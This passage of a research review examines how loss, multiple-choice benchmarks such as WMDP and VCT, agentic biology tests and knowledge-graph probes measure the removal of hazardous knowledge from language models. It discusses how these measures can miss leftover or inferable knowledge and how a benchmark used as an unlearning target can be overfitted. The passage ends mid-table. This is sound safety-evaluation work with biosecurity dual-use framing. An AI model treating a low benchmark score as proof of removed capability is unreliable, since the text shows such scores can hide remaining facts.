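A model can also keep giving the right answer after its loss rises. If it gives the right token a probability of 0.90 and its loss on that token then rises by 0.5, the probability falls to 0.55. That is still more than all the alternatives combined, so a user who asked the question would usually get the right answer. A rise in loss matters when it makes a wrong answer more likely than the right one, and the size of the rise needed differs from fact to fact.

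Loss also doesn't measure how important a fact is. Someone repairing a bicycle may need to know which of two chains fits. A model that went from certainty to an even guess between the two would lose essential knowledge, but its loss on that token would rise by only 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Forgetting the chain's brand name could raise the loss by 5 or more, because many other names are possible. Technical vocabulary tends to produce large changes in loss, but the fact that decides whether a task succeeds may depend on an ordinary word such as "before", "not" or "clockwise".

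Average loss is also a poor measure of small leaks. In an earlier experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The model's loss on Spanish then matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish. That is under 1 per cent of the 144 million unlabelled tokens, which is an impressive result for removing a language. But 965,000 tokens is several novels' worth of text, and a deciding fact may take up only one sentence.

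A model can have a high loss on a domain even when its knowledge of that domain is easy to restore. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, a model treated with an existing unlearning method had three times the loss on medical text of one trained with token filtering, but it recovered with far less further training.

### Checks against questions and answers

Rathi and Radford recognised that loss gives their method an unfair advantage, since token filtering stops the model from learning to predict exactly the tokens that the test scores. They therefore also gave their 1.8-billion-parameter models two sets of medical exam questions, one from Indian entrance exams and one based on the United States licensing exam. The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on both. Their scores in other subjects hardly fell, apart from a slight drop in biology after token filtering.

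They also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, judge the answers. The main text says that token filtering made answers ten times less likely to be correct, while the results caption puts the reduction at up to twentyfold. Document filtering had a milder effect. Some answers from filtered models were repetitive nonsense. One called bone cysts a type of bacteria and then kept repeating "bacteria". Other answers were fluent but wrong, like one that described dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease.

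This is the best evidence in the three studies that a large rise in loss goes with a real drop in ability. It also shows that the size of a slowdown is a poor guide to how much ability a model loses in practice. The slowdown from token filtering was more than 200 times that from document filtering, but both kinds of model scored near chance on the exams, which left little room to do worse. They differed clearly only on the open questions.

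They also trained simple classifiers on the activations of their smallest models to test what the models could tell apart. The token-filtered model distinguished medical from non-medical text about as well as an ordinary model, but was substantially worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. It had learned to recognise medical text without learning much about medicine. However, the test only compares whole branches of medicine, so it would not show whether the model knew a particular fact about neurology or infectious disease.

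### From proxy subjects to dangerous capability

All three groups are cautious about what their results imply for dangerous capabilities. Shilov and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept on models far smaller than the leading ones. Biology was about 4 per cent of their training data, probably a larger share than hazardous text would be. They also warn that filtering may work less well in practice than in their tests, because the most advanced models learn efficiently and might pick up a capability from the few examples that a filter missed. Rathi and Radford raise the same possibility, in which case the benefit of filtering would grow with model size up to a point and then shrink.

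Roland and colleagues add that removal has several aims, including general performance, robustness and cost, which no single metric can capture. They don't know how GRAM would interact with the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic's summary of the work, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, notes that the tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks. Some hazardous knowledge may also be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate the two cleanly. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models.

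Roland and colleagues cite research to support using loss as a predictor of practical performance, but that research studied ordinary models, not models with a subject removed. Of the three experiments, only the medical one uses questions to test whether the relationship holds after removal.

Text about a subject also differs from text that teaches a dangerous skill. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier looks for tokens related to medical knowledge, though ideally they would remove whatever gives the model the capability. The classifier might miss some influential tokens. Their loss test would probably not reveal this, because they used the same labelling method to train the filter and to choose which tokens to score. A medical token that the method missed would probably stay in the training data and be absent from the test.

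## Tests made of questions and short tasks

Average loss mixes the deciding facts with everything else in a text. A test made of questions can leave the rest out, because its writers choose which facts to ask about. One of the most widely used tests of this kind is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

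### The WMDP score

The tester gives the model a question with four options, labelled A to D, and takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. The score is the percentage of correct answers, so random guessing gets about 25%.

Every question counts equally, so a topic's share of the score depends on how many questions it has. Of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions, 1,455 cover one stage of an attack and 21 cover another. If a model lost everything it knew about the stage with 21 questions, its score would fall by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote more questions for the stage with 1,455, partly because they think it is often the hardest, but the questions within that stage still count equally.

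Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working sequence of steps. They also respond to the objection that the true bottleneck is equipment or materials. They argue that those barriers may weaken as laboratory automation and outsourcing spread, that some knowledge helps people get around them, and that knowledge of worse threats raises the expected harm even if the barriers stay. These are good reasons to test knowledge, but they do not show that every piece of knowledge should count equally.

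They then applied their unlearning method to two openly available models and used MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, to check that the models kept their general knowledge.

| Percentage correct, before and after unlearning | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B (7 billion parameters) | 65.5, 29.3 | 42.9, 24.9 | 58.5, 57.0 |
| Yi-34B (34 billion parameters) | 76.3, 30.9 | 45.8, 29.2 | 72.9, 69.0 |

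The biology scores after unlearning are slightly above chance. On the 1,520 biology questions that Li and colleagues list, a model that knew 87 answers and guessed the rest would score 29.3 per cent on average, and one that knew 120 would score 30.9. An average this low rules out broad knowledge of the subject, but the model could still know dozens of facts, and the average does not show which ones.

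### The 122 withheld questions

While writing the benchmark, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. They later gave these questions to both models, before and after unlearning, to check whether the public questions were a fair proxy for them. Each time, the model's accuracy was similar on the withheld and public questions.

This is the best direct evidence for relying on an average. The unlearning method used only biology papers and ordinary text, not the benchmark questions. If it had removed the milder knowledge and left the sensitive knowledge intact, accuracy would have fallen on the public questions and stayed high on the withheld ones, but this did not happen with either model.

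But the check compares one average with another. A model that guessed on all 122 questions would get about 30 right, give or take 5. A model that knew five of the answers and guessed the rest would get about 34. The check could not reliably distinguish these two models, even though five facts might be enough to decide whether a project succeeds.

Experts flagged the withheld questions as sensitive based on their own ideas of what was risky. The questions are not necessarily decisive, because a user may be able to find a flagged fact elsewhere or may not need it.

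Another weakness is that there are only four pairs of scores, from two models before and after one kind of unlearning. The two pairs from after unlearning are near chance, and any method strong enough to push both scores to chance will make them agree, whether or not the individual facts tend to disappear together. Weaker unlearning that left the public score at 40 or 50 per cent would have been a harder test of the proxy.

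The public and withheld questions may also share sources. The forget set included the papers that the question writers used for the public biology questions. If the withheld questions came from the same papers, the check provides little evidence about facts that appear only in other sources.

### Right answers without the fact

Two sets of questions can also agree because the same test-taking tricks work on both. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent on the WMDP biology questions. This rule requires no knowledge of biology, but it does almost as well as their own unfiltered model. They trained that model on 550 billion tokens, stopping when it reached 50 per cent.

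To reduce this problem, they made two smaller sets from the biology questions:

- **868 questions with the options shown.** They dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone.
- **1,076 questions with the options hidden.** The model sees only the question. The tester measures how well it predicts each of the four answers, corrects for their length, and counts the best-predicted one as its choice. This set leaves out questions that make sense only when all the options are visible.

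The first set shows how common the shortcuts are. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes a version of WMDP with 1,273 biology questions. If O'Brien and colleagues started from that version, they dropped 405 questions, or almost a third. By comparison, three models guessing independently at random would all be right on only one question in 64.

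Dropping these questions makes the score a better measure of knowledge, but it may also remove an important fact from the test, because a question can cover one even if its three wrong answers are implausible.

O'Brien and colleagues used the two sets to test data filtering on 6.9-billion-parameter models that they trained from scratch. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 biology papers. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. Their weaker filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored some.

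The study compared filtering with circuit breaking, a kind of unlearning that disrupts a model's activations when it processes text on the unwanted subject. With the options hidden, the filtered models scored at about chance, and filtering suppressed knowledge slightly better than circuit breaking did. With the options shown, filtering still lowered the score, but circuit breaking lowered it more. Neither method noticeably damaged unrelated abilities.

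Which method removed more knowledge therefore depends on the format of the test. The filtered models may have used shortcuts that survived in the 868 questions, or they may have recognised some right answers that they could not have produced. Recognition can be enough to help a user. Multiple choice is closer to the problem of someone who has two bicycle chains and asks which one fits. Someone who does not know that chains come in different sizes can't list the options, so the model has to produce an answer without them.

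A failed experiment gives another reason to distrust small changes in the score. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to contain false information, then added the rewritten papers to the training data. They expected this to lower scores, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that biology-sounding text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. If so, a model's score can rise even if it has learned no accurate information.

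### What a general benchmark misses

Averages can also hide damage to the knowledge that developers want to keep. In the unlearning experiment by Li and colleagues, Zephyr-7B lost only 1.5 points on MMLU overall, but its score on the virology questions fell from 52.4 to 22.9, slightly below chance. Its score in college biology hardly changed. Virology is one of MMLU's 57 subjects, so even a complete loss there has little effect on the overall score.

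Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for such losses in more detail in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. They define a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly, and that could not be answered from the forget set. The models they tested included one that Li and colleagues had released after unlearning.

They wrote one set of questions about harmless topics related to keywords from the forget set. For another set, they trained a second model to write questions, rewarding it when the unlearned model answered poorly. A language model then graded all the answers from 1 to 10.

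| | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Answers with the lowest grade after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from keywords (105) | 7.8 | 4.5 | 45.7% |
| Questions from the search (75) | 7.7 | 1.0 | 98.7% |
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.4% | |

The search selected questions that the unlearned model failed on, so the figure of 98.7 per cent does not estimate how often an ordinary user would get nonsense. The keyword questions are a better guide to that, because Ko and colleagues wrote them without looking at the unlearned model's answers. Nearly half of the model's answers to them got the lowest grade, which usually meant that the answer was incomplete or gibberish.

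Ko and colleagues had little success fixing the failures as they found them. Using a different unlearning method and a different forget set, they added the questions they had found to the retain set, repeated the unlearning and searched again. They did this three times. In each new search, between 87 and 95 per cent of the questions led to answers with the lowest grade, compared with 89 per cent at the start.

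These results cover only harmless knowledge that a model lost, so they don't show how much hazardous knowledge it kept. But they show that real removals can be so uneven that a broad average barely changes despite large changes in narrow areas. The earlier example with the radio manuals only assumed this.

### Questions about practical problems

WMDP draws many of its questions from open-access papers, which a user could also read. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio instead built its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from questions about troubleshooting complex virology protocols. Many of the questions combine text with images. According to Ho and Berg, the question writers aimed for questions that were relevant in practice, often relied on tacit knowledge, and couldn't be answered by searching the internet.

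VCT therefore selects for knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere much more directly than WMDP does. It does not select in the same way for whether the knowledge is necessary, so a question can describe a real problem that a user could avoid, or one that delays the work without stopping it.

Under the recommended scoring, each question comes with several statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks all the correct ones and none of the others. This works like the O-ring model on a small scale. If a model judged each of five statements correctly with a probability of 0.8, independently, it would get about a third of the questions right. A modest improvement to 0.9 would nearly double its score, to 59 per cent.

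Each question counts equally towards the total. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. In June 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8 per cent, roughly twice the experts' average. The total does not show whether o3's errors were on minor complications or on problems that would have stopped the work.

Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models described the VCT as saturated, or no longer able to measure progress, because models had outscored the experts. Ho and Berg think that was probably a mistake, since 43.8 per cent is well short of a perfect score. The experts' average is a useful comparison, but it is not the level at which a user has enough help to succeed.

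### Questions grouped by task

Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, derive benchmark questions from what an attacker would have to do. They point out that a low total score can be misleading. Even if a model fails 75 per cent of the questions in a benchmark, the 25 per cent it gets right might together amount to fairly complete instructions for one task.

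The work covers only bacteria. Ten biosecurity experts helped divide an attack into 9 categories and 27 elements, and then listed 117 tasks. They labelled each task as essential or merely helpful, recorded whether it applied to every kind of attack or only some, and estimated how much AI could help with it.

Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask while working on these tasks. The researchers included non-experts because beginners ask different questions from specialists. They removed questions that were easy to answer without AI or were about terrorism in general, and merged duplicates, which left 1,361. The framework therefore accounts for both whether information is necessary and whether a user could find it elsewhere.

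A plain average over the questions would still lose this information. The smallest of the nine categories has 30 questions and the largest has 279, so the largest would count about nine times as much. At least three people wrote questions for each task, and five wrote them for tasks where the experts thought AI could help extensively. More writers tend to produce more questions, so a plain average might give more weight to tasks that AI helps with, whether or not they are essential.

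Ackerman and colleagues recommend reporting results in groups. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, divided into 10 groups of 10. One gets 4 right in every group, for a total of 40. The other gets every question right in five groups and none in the other five, for a total of 50.

The second model has the higher total, but which model would help a user more depends on what the groups represent. If each group were a necessary step, the share of right answers were the chance of passing that step, and the user had no other help, the user would succeed about once in 10,000 attempts with the first model and never with the second. If the user could already do the five steps that the second model knew nothing about, they would always succeed with the second model but only about once in 100 attempts with the first.

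Grouping also addresses a problem the paper calls multicollinearity. If one underlying ability helps with 20 questions, a single improvement in that ability is counted 20 times. Without groups, this would look like broad progress.

Even a task labelled essential may have a way around it, because the experts concluded that an attack can take alternative routes and return to earlier steps. As far as the authors knew, nobody involved had ever carried out such an attack, so they had to reason from past cases. Outsiders cannot check the labels, because the authors restricted the full task list to vetted users in case it served as a blueprint. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) adds that the framework has no explicit rubric for how misuse escalates in seriousness.

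This first paper presents tasks and questions but no model scores. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) covers the use of the resulting dataset.

### Tests in which the model does the work

A model that can answer questions about a task may still be unable to do it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which are models that can use software tools and work through several steps. The agents have to design pieces of DNA that would join together, design pieces that would pass the safety checks run by DNA suppliers, and write code for a laboratory robot. A program checks most of what matters in the agents' output, so no human grader has to judge how convincing it sounds.

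For comparison, the researchers recruited biologists who had a PhD or equivalent experience and at least two years of experience programming in Python. The biologists had up to five hours for each task and were not allowed to use AI.

| Task | Average scores of models that answered | Average score of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Passing suppliers' safety checks | 0.39 to 0.78 | 0.22 |
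| Programming a laboratory robot | 0.51 to 1.00 | 0.20 |

The eight models included several from 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on designing DNA pieces, although it refused more than half of those requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored perfectly on programming the robot. Models did best on tasks with published instructions and worse on the safety checks, which had no published method.

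The gap between models and experts probably overstates the models' advantage in biology. All three tasks involved writing code, and some experts lost marks for programming errors. Liu and colleagues note that a biologist would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand. They also suspect that the experts would have done better with early feedback.

Liu and colleagues report the three tasks separately, so an overall average cannot hide weakness in one of them. Within each task, however, they give partial credit for every criterion the output meets. Suppose a task had four equally weighted criteria, and an output was usable only if it met all of them. An agent that always missed the same criterion would score 0.75 and never produce a usable output. An agent that met all four in three runs out of four and none in the other would also average 0.75, but most of its outputs would be usable.

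For the same reason, multiplying the three scores would not give the chance of completing all three tasks. The paper proposes that such benchmarks cover successive steps of a pathway, so that developers can estimate the chance of completing the whole pathway. This estimate would require measuring how often agents fully complete each step, preferably with each agent continuing from its own earlier work.

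The scores also leave out refusals. Three models refused every request in the task on safety checks, and a fourth refused more than 90 per cent. Excluding refusals is sensible for measuring ability, because a refusal does not show that a model lacks the knowledge. But it means the benchmark does not measure those models' ability on that task.

An experiment with a real robot shows how much test conditions matter. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the code, and a human assistant ran it and passed any error messages back. The model usually corrected the mistake on its next try. All three runs succeeded, which was a better rate than in the simulated version of the task. Liu and colleagues suggest that the rates differed because the model did not always check its work in the simulator, while in the laboratory the human assistant kept trying the code until it ran.

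ABC-Bench is less suited to measuring knowledge removal. The agents could search the web in two of the three tasks, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use information they were given. A model that had lost its knowledge of a subject might therefore still complete the task. Its score would then be a poor measure of what it knows, but perhaps a better guide to how useful it is.

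In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, the researchers chose technically demanding tasks that they could score objectively. The article describes these tasks as a narrow slice of the abilities an attacker would need. Selecting tasks that a program can score favours work done on a computer, whether or not that work includes the most important steps.

### Epoch AI's criticism

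Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in June 2025, reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI developers. Automatically graded benchmarks made up around 40 per cent of Anthropic's tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Four of the eight developers had published no information on whether they tested for biological risk.

Ho and Berg mainly complain that high benchmark scores are hard to interpret. Models had quickly reached or passed expert level on most public tests, but the tests leave out many complications of real work. Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative than WMDP, whose questions they compare to a science quiz. They also criticise a set of questions in another benchmark, LAB-Bench, in which models look for errors that the question writers added to published protocols, because a real user could look up the correct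 protocol.

Li and colleagues consider a low WMDP score a good sign that a model adds little risk. That is reasonable if nobody has trained the model to do badly on the test, but less so after unlearning. They designed WMDP partly as a target for unlearning, and their forget set contained the papers behind its biology questions. A developer who tries many unlearning methods and keeps the one with the lowest WMDP score may pick a method that works particularly well on WMDP.

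The problem with the private tests is that readers cannot tell what they measure. Ho and Berg cite a trial in which Anthropic compared people using Claude Opus 4 with people using only the internet. The internet group scored 25 per cent, and one threshold for serious concern was five times that, or 125 per cent. Anthropic had not said whether scores could go above 100 per cent. Ho and Berg accept that disclosing some details could help attackers, but they do not accept that disclosing the range of the scale would.

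*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) makes a similar point about a private set of 33 questions that Anthropic used for the same model. Without an example, readers cannot tell whether the questions require recall of facts or something harder. A reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), asks developers to connect each test to a specific threat. Its sample text describes the assumed attacker's education and budget, names the barrier the attacker is assumed to face, and explains how the test relates to that barrier. Readers could then see and dispute the developer's choice of barrier, though this information would not prove the choice right.

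People who doubt that language models add much biological risk object that written tests miss hands-on skill and access to laboratories. Ho and Berg agree that the tests hardly measure either, but reply that virology experts do not seem to rank hands-on skill far above other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that the tests are not strong evidence that amateurs could build a biological weapon with AI, but that Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautions because the tests could not rule it out. *BioTIER* (2026) also describes an important gap between knowledge on benchmarks and ability in a laboratory, while noting signs that AI helped people with some individual subtasks.

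Some developers already use question benchmarks as a first screen. The safety framework of the technology company G42, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists WMDP and LAB-Bench under preliminary evaluations. The framework's more ambitious tests have people do safe laboratory work with and without a language model. Used this way, a benchmark only has to identify models that need closer study, which is much less demanding than showing that a removal of knowledge succeeded.

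### Weighting by importance

A developer could also keep the questions and change how much each one counts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which people wrote plans with a model's help. Graders marked each plan as passing or failing on 14 indicators, weighted by their importance to overall success.

This is better than equal weighting, but a weighted average still lets high scores on some indicators make up for failure on others. Suppose one indicator is essential and carries 20 per cent of the marks, while the others are helpful but optional. A plan that fails only the essential indicator scores 80 per cent but cannot work, while a plan that passes it and earns half of the remaining marks scores 60 per cent and might work. Raising the essential indicator's weight to 50 per cent would rank the plans correctly, at 50 and 75 per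 cent, but the plan that cannot work would still get half the marks.

A scoring rule that matched the definition of a bottleneck would give a plan no credit for overall success if it failed at a step its user could not get around. The labels that Ackerman and colleagues collected contain some of the information such a rule would need. The original scoring of WMDP and the VCT uses no such labels.

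## Tests that follow the links between facts

A question benchmark scores each answer separately, but people and models can work out one fact from others. Suppose a developer removes from a model the fact that a bicycle's left pedal unscrews clockwise. A user who can still learn from the model that the left pedal has a left-hand thread, and that left-hand threads unscrew clockwise, can work out the removed fact. Since 2024, several research groups have built tests for this kind of leftover knowledge.

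### Facts as a graph

A knowledge graph represents facts as links between things. Each thing, such as a person, company or building, is a node. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, like (Paris, capital of, France), which you can picture as a labelled arrow from one node to another. Arrows joined end to end make a path.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give an example involving an architecture firm and a building in Toronto. They trained a model to forget this triple:

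(B+H Architects, created, Brookfield Place)

The model became unsure of that fact, but it still held two others:

- (B+H Architects, is known for, Brookfield Office Properties)
- (Brookfield Office Properties, owns, Brookfield Place)

These two facts link the firm to the building through the building's owner. A second language model, acting as a judge, could still infer from them that the firm designed the building. This is a good guess but not a proof, since an architect can be known for working with a property company without having designed everything the company owns.

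Removal can also fail in the other direction, when a model still answers questions that depend on the removed fact. In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking where Tesla's chief executive was born after the model should have forgotten who that is. They tested this with about a thousand chained questions, most of which depended on one removed fact.

| Percentage correct, before and after unlearning | Removed facts, asked directly | Chained questions |
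|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 99.2, 66.8 | 98.1, 90.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 89.1, 36.6 | 81.4, 88.5 |

The Llama result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model still knew two thirds of the facts it was supposed to have lost. Phi-3.5-Mini lost most of them but got better at the chained questions. Part of that improvement probably came from extra training on the retain set, which also raised its score on chained questions about retained facts. Some chained answers may also be easy to guess without the missing link.

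### Deep unlearning

The idea of testing what a model's remaining facts imply comes from Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They call a removal superficial if it deletes only the target fact, and deep if nobody could deduce the target from what is left. Let K be the set of facts that the model knew, U the set that unlearning removed, and Ω(K \ U) everything that follows from the remaining facts under a fixed list of rules. The method has deeply unlearned the target k if

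k ∉ Ω(K \ U)

One of their rules is that if X's husband is Z, and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. Removing from a model the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child may leave intact the facts that Xavier Ross is her husband and that he is Wyatt's father. Removing either of those facts would block this deduction, but other rules may lead to the same conclusion through siblings or a mother. Removing one fact deeply can require removing more than ten facts.

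A minimal set is a group of facts whose removal blocks every deduction, with no fact in it that the developer could have spared. There are often several such sets for one target. Wu and colleagues score a method on two measures:

- **Recall** is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever set it came closest to removing completely.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all the facts outside that set that the model kept.

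Researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details, taught these to four models, and then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. No method averaged 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The highest accuracy with a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, meaning that the model lost nearly a quarter of the other facts when it was made to forget one. Removing only the target fact did little damage.

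Recall measures partial progress, so even a recall of 0.8 is a failure under the strict definition, which requires a method to remove every fact in at least one minimal set. If the method has removed only eight of the ten facts in the closest minimal set, the target still follows from what remains.

### Drawing the remaining links out of a model

Family relationships follow tidy rules, but most knowledge does not. A model may also half-know a fact. Wei and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed rules with a judge, and attached a confidence score to every fact. Their test works as follows:

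1. **Choose the targets.** They used YAGO3-10, a public knowledge graph with more than a million triples, built largely from Wikipedia. For each model they picked 200 facts that it knew confidently, then applied an unlearning method.
2. **Ask about nearby links.** A model has no list of what it knows, so YAGO3-10 supplies the candidates. Starting from the target's subject, the researchers ask the unlearned model whether various relations hold between that subject and nearby entities. They keep the links that the model affirms with enough confidence.
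3. **Extend the paths.** They repeat the questions from each entity they have reached, up to three links from the start, and keep only the paths that arrive at the target's object. The result is the supporting subgraph. It can include the direct link, if that survived.
4. **Ask the judge.** OpenAI's o4-mini receives the subgraph and rates from 0 to 5 how well the target follows from it. Its instructions forbid it to use any other knowledge.

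For each link, the model chooses between "yes", "no" and "unknown". The researchers adjust the probabilities of these answers so that they match how often the model is right, then compute the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −(p_yes log₂ p_yes + p_no log₂ p_no + p_unknown log₂ p_unknown)

| Probabilities of the three answers | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.28 |
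| 0.72, 0.14, 0.14 | 1.14 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1.00 |
| one third each | 1.58 |

A link enters the subgraph if the model's answer is "yes" and the entropy is at most 1. In the Toronto example, unlearning raised the entropy of the target fact from 0.252 to 1.127, so the fact no longer qualified. The entropy of the link from the architects to the property company rose only from 0.134 to 0.512, and that of the link from the company to the building from 0.110 to 0.441. With entropy that low, a model that answers "yes" gives that answer a probability of about 0.9.

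An entropy above 1 does not show that a fact is gone from the model. As the second row of the table shows, a model can be above that threshold and still give "yes" a far higher probability than any other answer, so its best answer would be right.

### How far the scores fall

The final score is the average relative fall in the judge's rating:

score = (rating before − rating after) / rating before

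A target whose rating falls from 5 to 1 scores 0.8, and one whose rating does not change scores 0. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also calculated a fact-by-fact version, in which the judge sees only the target and the model's confidence in it.

They tried five unlearning methods on two models. They trained either all the parameters or a small added set (a technique called LoRA), and presented the targets either as sentences or as questions. That makes 40 combinations, of which these are six:

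| Model, method and format | Fact alone | With linked facts | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SCRUB, questions | 0.959 | 0.658 | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO with LoRA, questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO with LoRA, sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SCRUB, questions | 0.963 | 0.941 | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NegGrad+, sentences | 0.702 | 0.534 | 84.8% |
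| Qwen2.5 7B, gradient ascent with LoRA, questions | 0.474 | 0.289 | 92.9% |

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler version that limits how far the model drifts from the original. NegGrad+ and SCRUB also train on a retain set.

Scoring each fact alone gave too high a score in all 40 combinations, though usually not by a wide margin. The score with linked facts was at least 20 per cent lower in most combinations and over 30 per cent lower in more than half. Tiny starting scores inflate some of these percentages. In one case the score fell from 0.016 to −0.025, a drop of 256 per cent, although the method had almost no effect by either measure. In absolute terms, the largest drop was 0.30, for SCRUB on Llama, and every other drop was under 0.2.

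The last column of the table, which is at least as worrying, shows how often the model's answers stayed the same for 2,000 nearby facts that were irrelevant to the targets. Among the combinations that left at least 80 per cent of those answers unchanged, the best score with linked facts was 0.585. Methods that scored much higher did so partly by changing many of the answers about nearby facts. SCRUB changed more than 85 per cent of Llama's answers about them, yet the model's score on MMLU, the general exam benchmark, went from 63.3 to 63.8 per cent.

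The scores also depend on the confidence threshold for including a link. When the researchers raised it, unlearning looked more effective because fewer supporting facts reached the judge. They conclude that facts the model holds only weakly can still help someone infer the target.

In a check on 50 targets, the judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. The judge sometimes gave higher ratings than the students when a subgraph had 50 to 100 facts and the students had trouble finding every path. It also sometimes missed an inference of several steps that the students had noticed. The test can also miss support that is absent from YAGO3-10, so a fact that passes may still be inferable. On the other hand, the judge receives all the relevant facts together, while a real user would have to think of asking for them.

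### GONE

Using another model to judge every subgraph takes extra computation and adds a source of error. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) instead compares the unlearned model's answers to questions with the correct answers. The benchmark covers 212 entities, with facts from Wikidata, a public database, and ConceptNet, a collection of common-sense associations. Of its 1,614 questions and fill-in-the-blank statements about removed knowledge, 510 require following two or three links between facts.

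The benchmark's main purpose is to separate three outcomes that a single average would mix: whether the model forgot the fact, whether it can still reach the fact by reasoning, and whether it lost other facts about the same entity. Suppose the fact to be removed is that Einstein won a Nobel Prize. The benchmark has questions that test this fact directly, paraphrased, in reverse (starting from the prize), and as part of a longer chain. It also tests facts the model should have kept, such as where Einstein was born. Dahal and colleagues chose these retained facts so that no path of up to three links connects them to the removed answer. Only the direct questions appear in the unlearning data.

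The forgetting score is 1 minus the overlap between the words of the right answer and those of the model's answer, so a higher score means the model has forgotten more. For retained facts, the score is the overlap itself.

| Wikidata questions | Direct | Reversed | Several links | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before unlearning | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
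| Llama 3 8B, NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| Mistral 7B, before unlearning | 0.253 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
| Mistral 7B, gradient ascent | 0.985 | 0.322 | 0.778 | 0.834 |
| Mistral 7B, NEDS | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

After gradient ascent, Mistral almost completely stopped giving the removed answers to direct questions but became slightly better at answering the reversed ones. A benchmark with only direct questions would have shown near-perfect removal.

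Mistral's score on questions with several links was already 0.582 before unlearning, so the 0.778 after gradient ascent is a much smaller change than it seems. The researchers had kept only questions that the original models answered correctly, so the 0.582 suggests that the scoring penalises correct answers that are worded differently. Llama's score on retained facts rose from 0.728 to 0.938 after NPO, although unlearning is unlikely to have taught it anything about those facts. The models may have started to word their answers more like the expected ones.

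A high forgetting score also does not show why the right words are missing from a model's answers. A method called ICU scored 1.000 for forgetting when Llama was asked direct questions, but the model refused 71.5 per cent of the time and its score for retained facts fell to 0.273.

NEDS, the method that Dahal and colleagues propose, suppresses the target fact while training the model to retain up to ten closely related facts. It did best overall, but those related facts might let somebody infer the target. GONE tests whether the unlearned model gives the answer itself. It does not give a judge the related facts that remain, so a perfect score on questions with several links does not show that NEDS would do well in the test by Wei and colleagues.

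### Which routes and which facts survive

Most tests of linked facts use simple chains, in which one fact leads to the next. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, wrote questions for six kinds of reasoning and found that success on one kind says little about the others. These are their results for two methods on the same model, Qwen3-14B, as the percentage by which accuracy fell:

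| | Direct question | Chain | Ruling out alternatives | Reasoning back from a false consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
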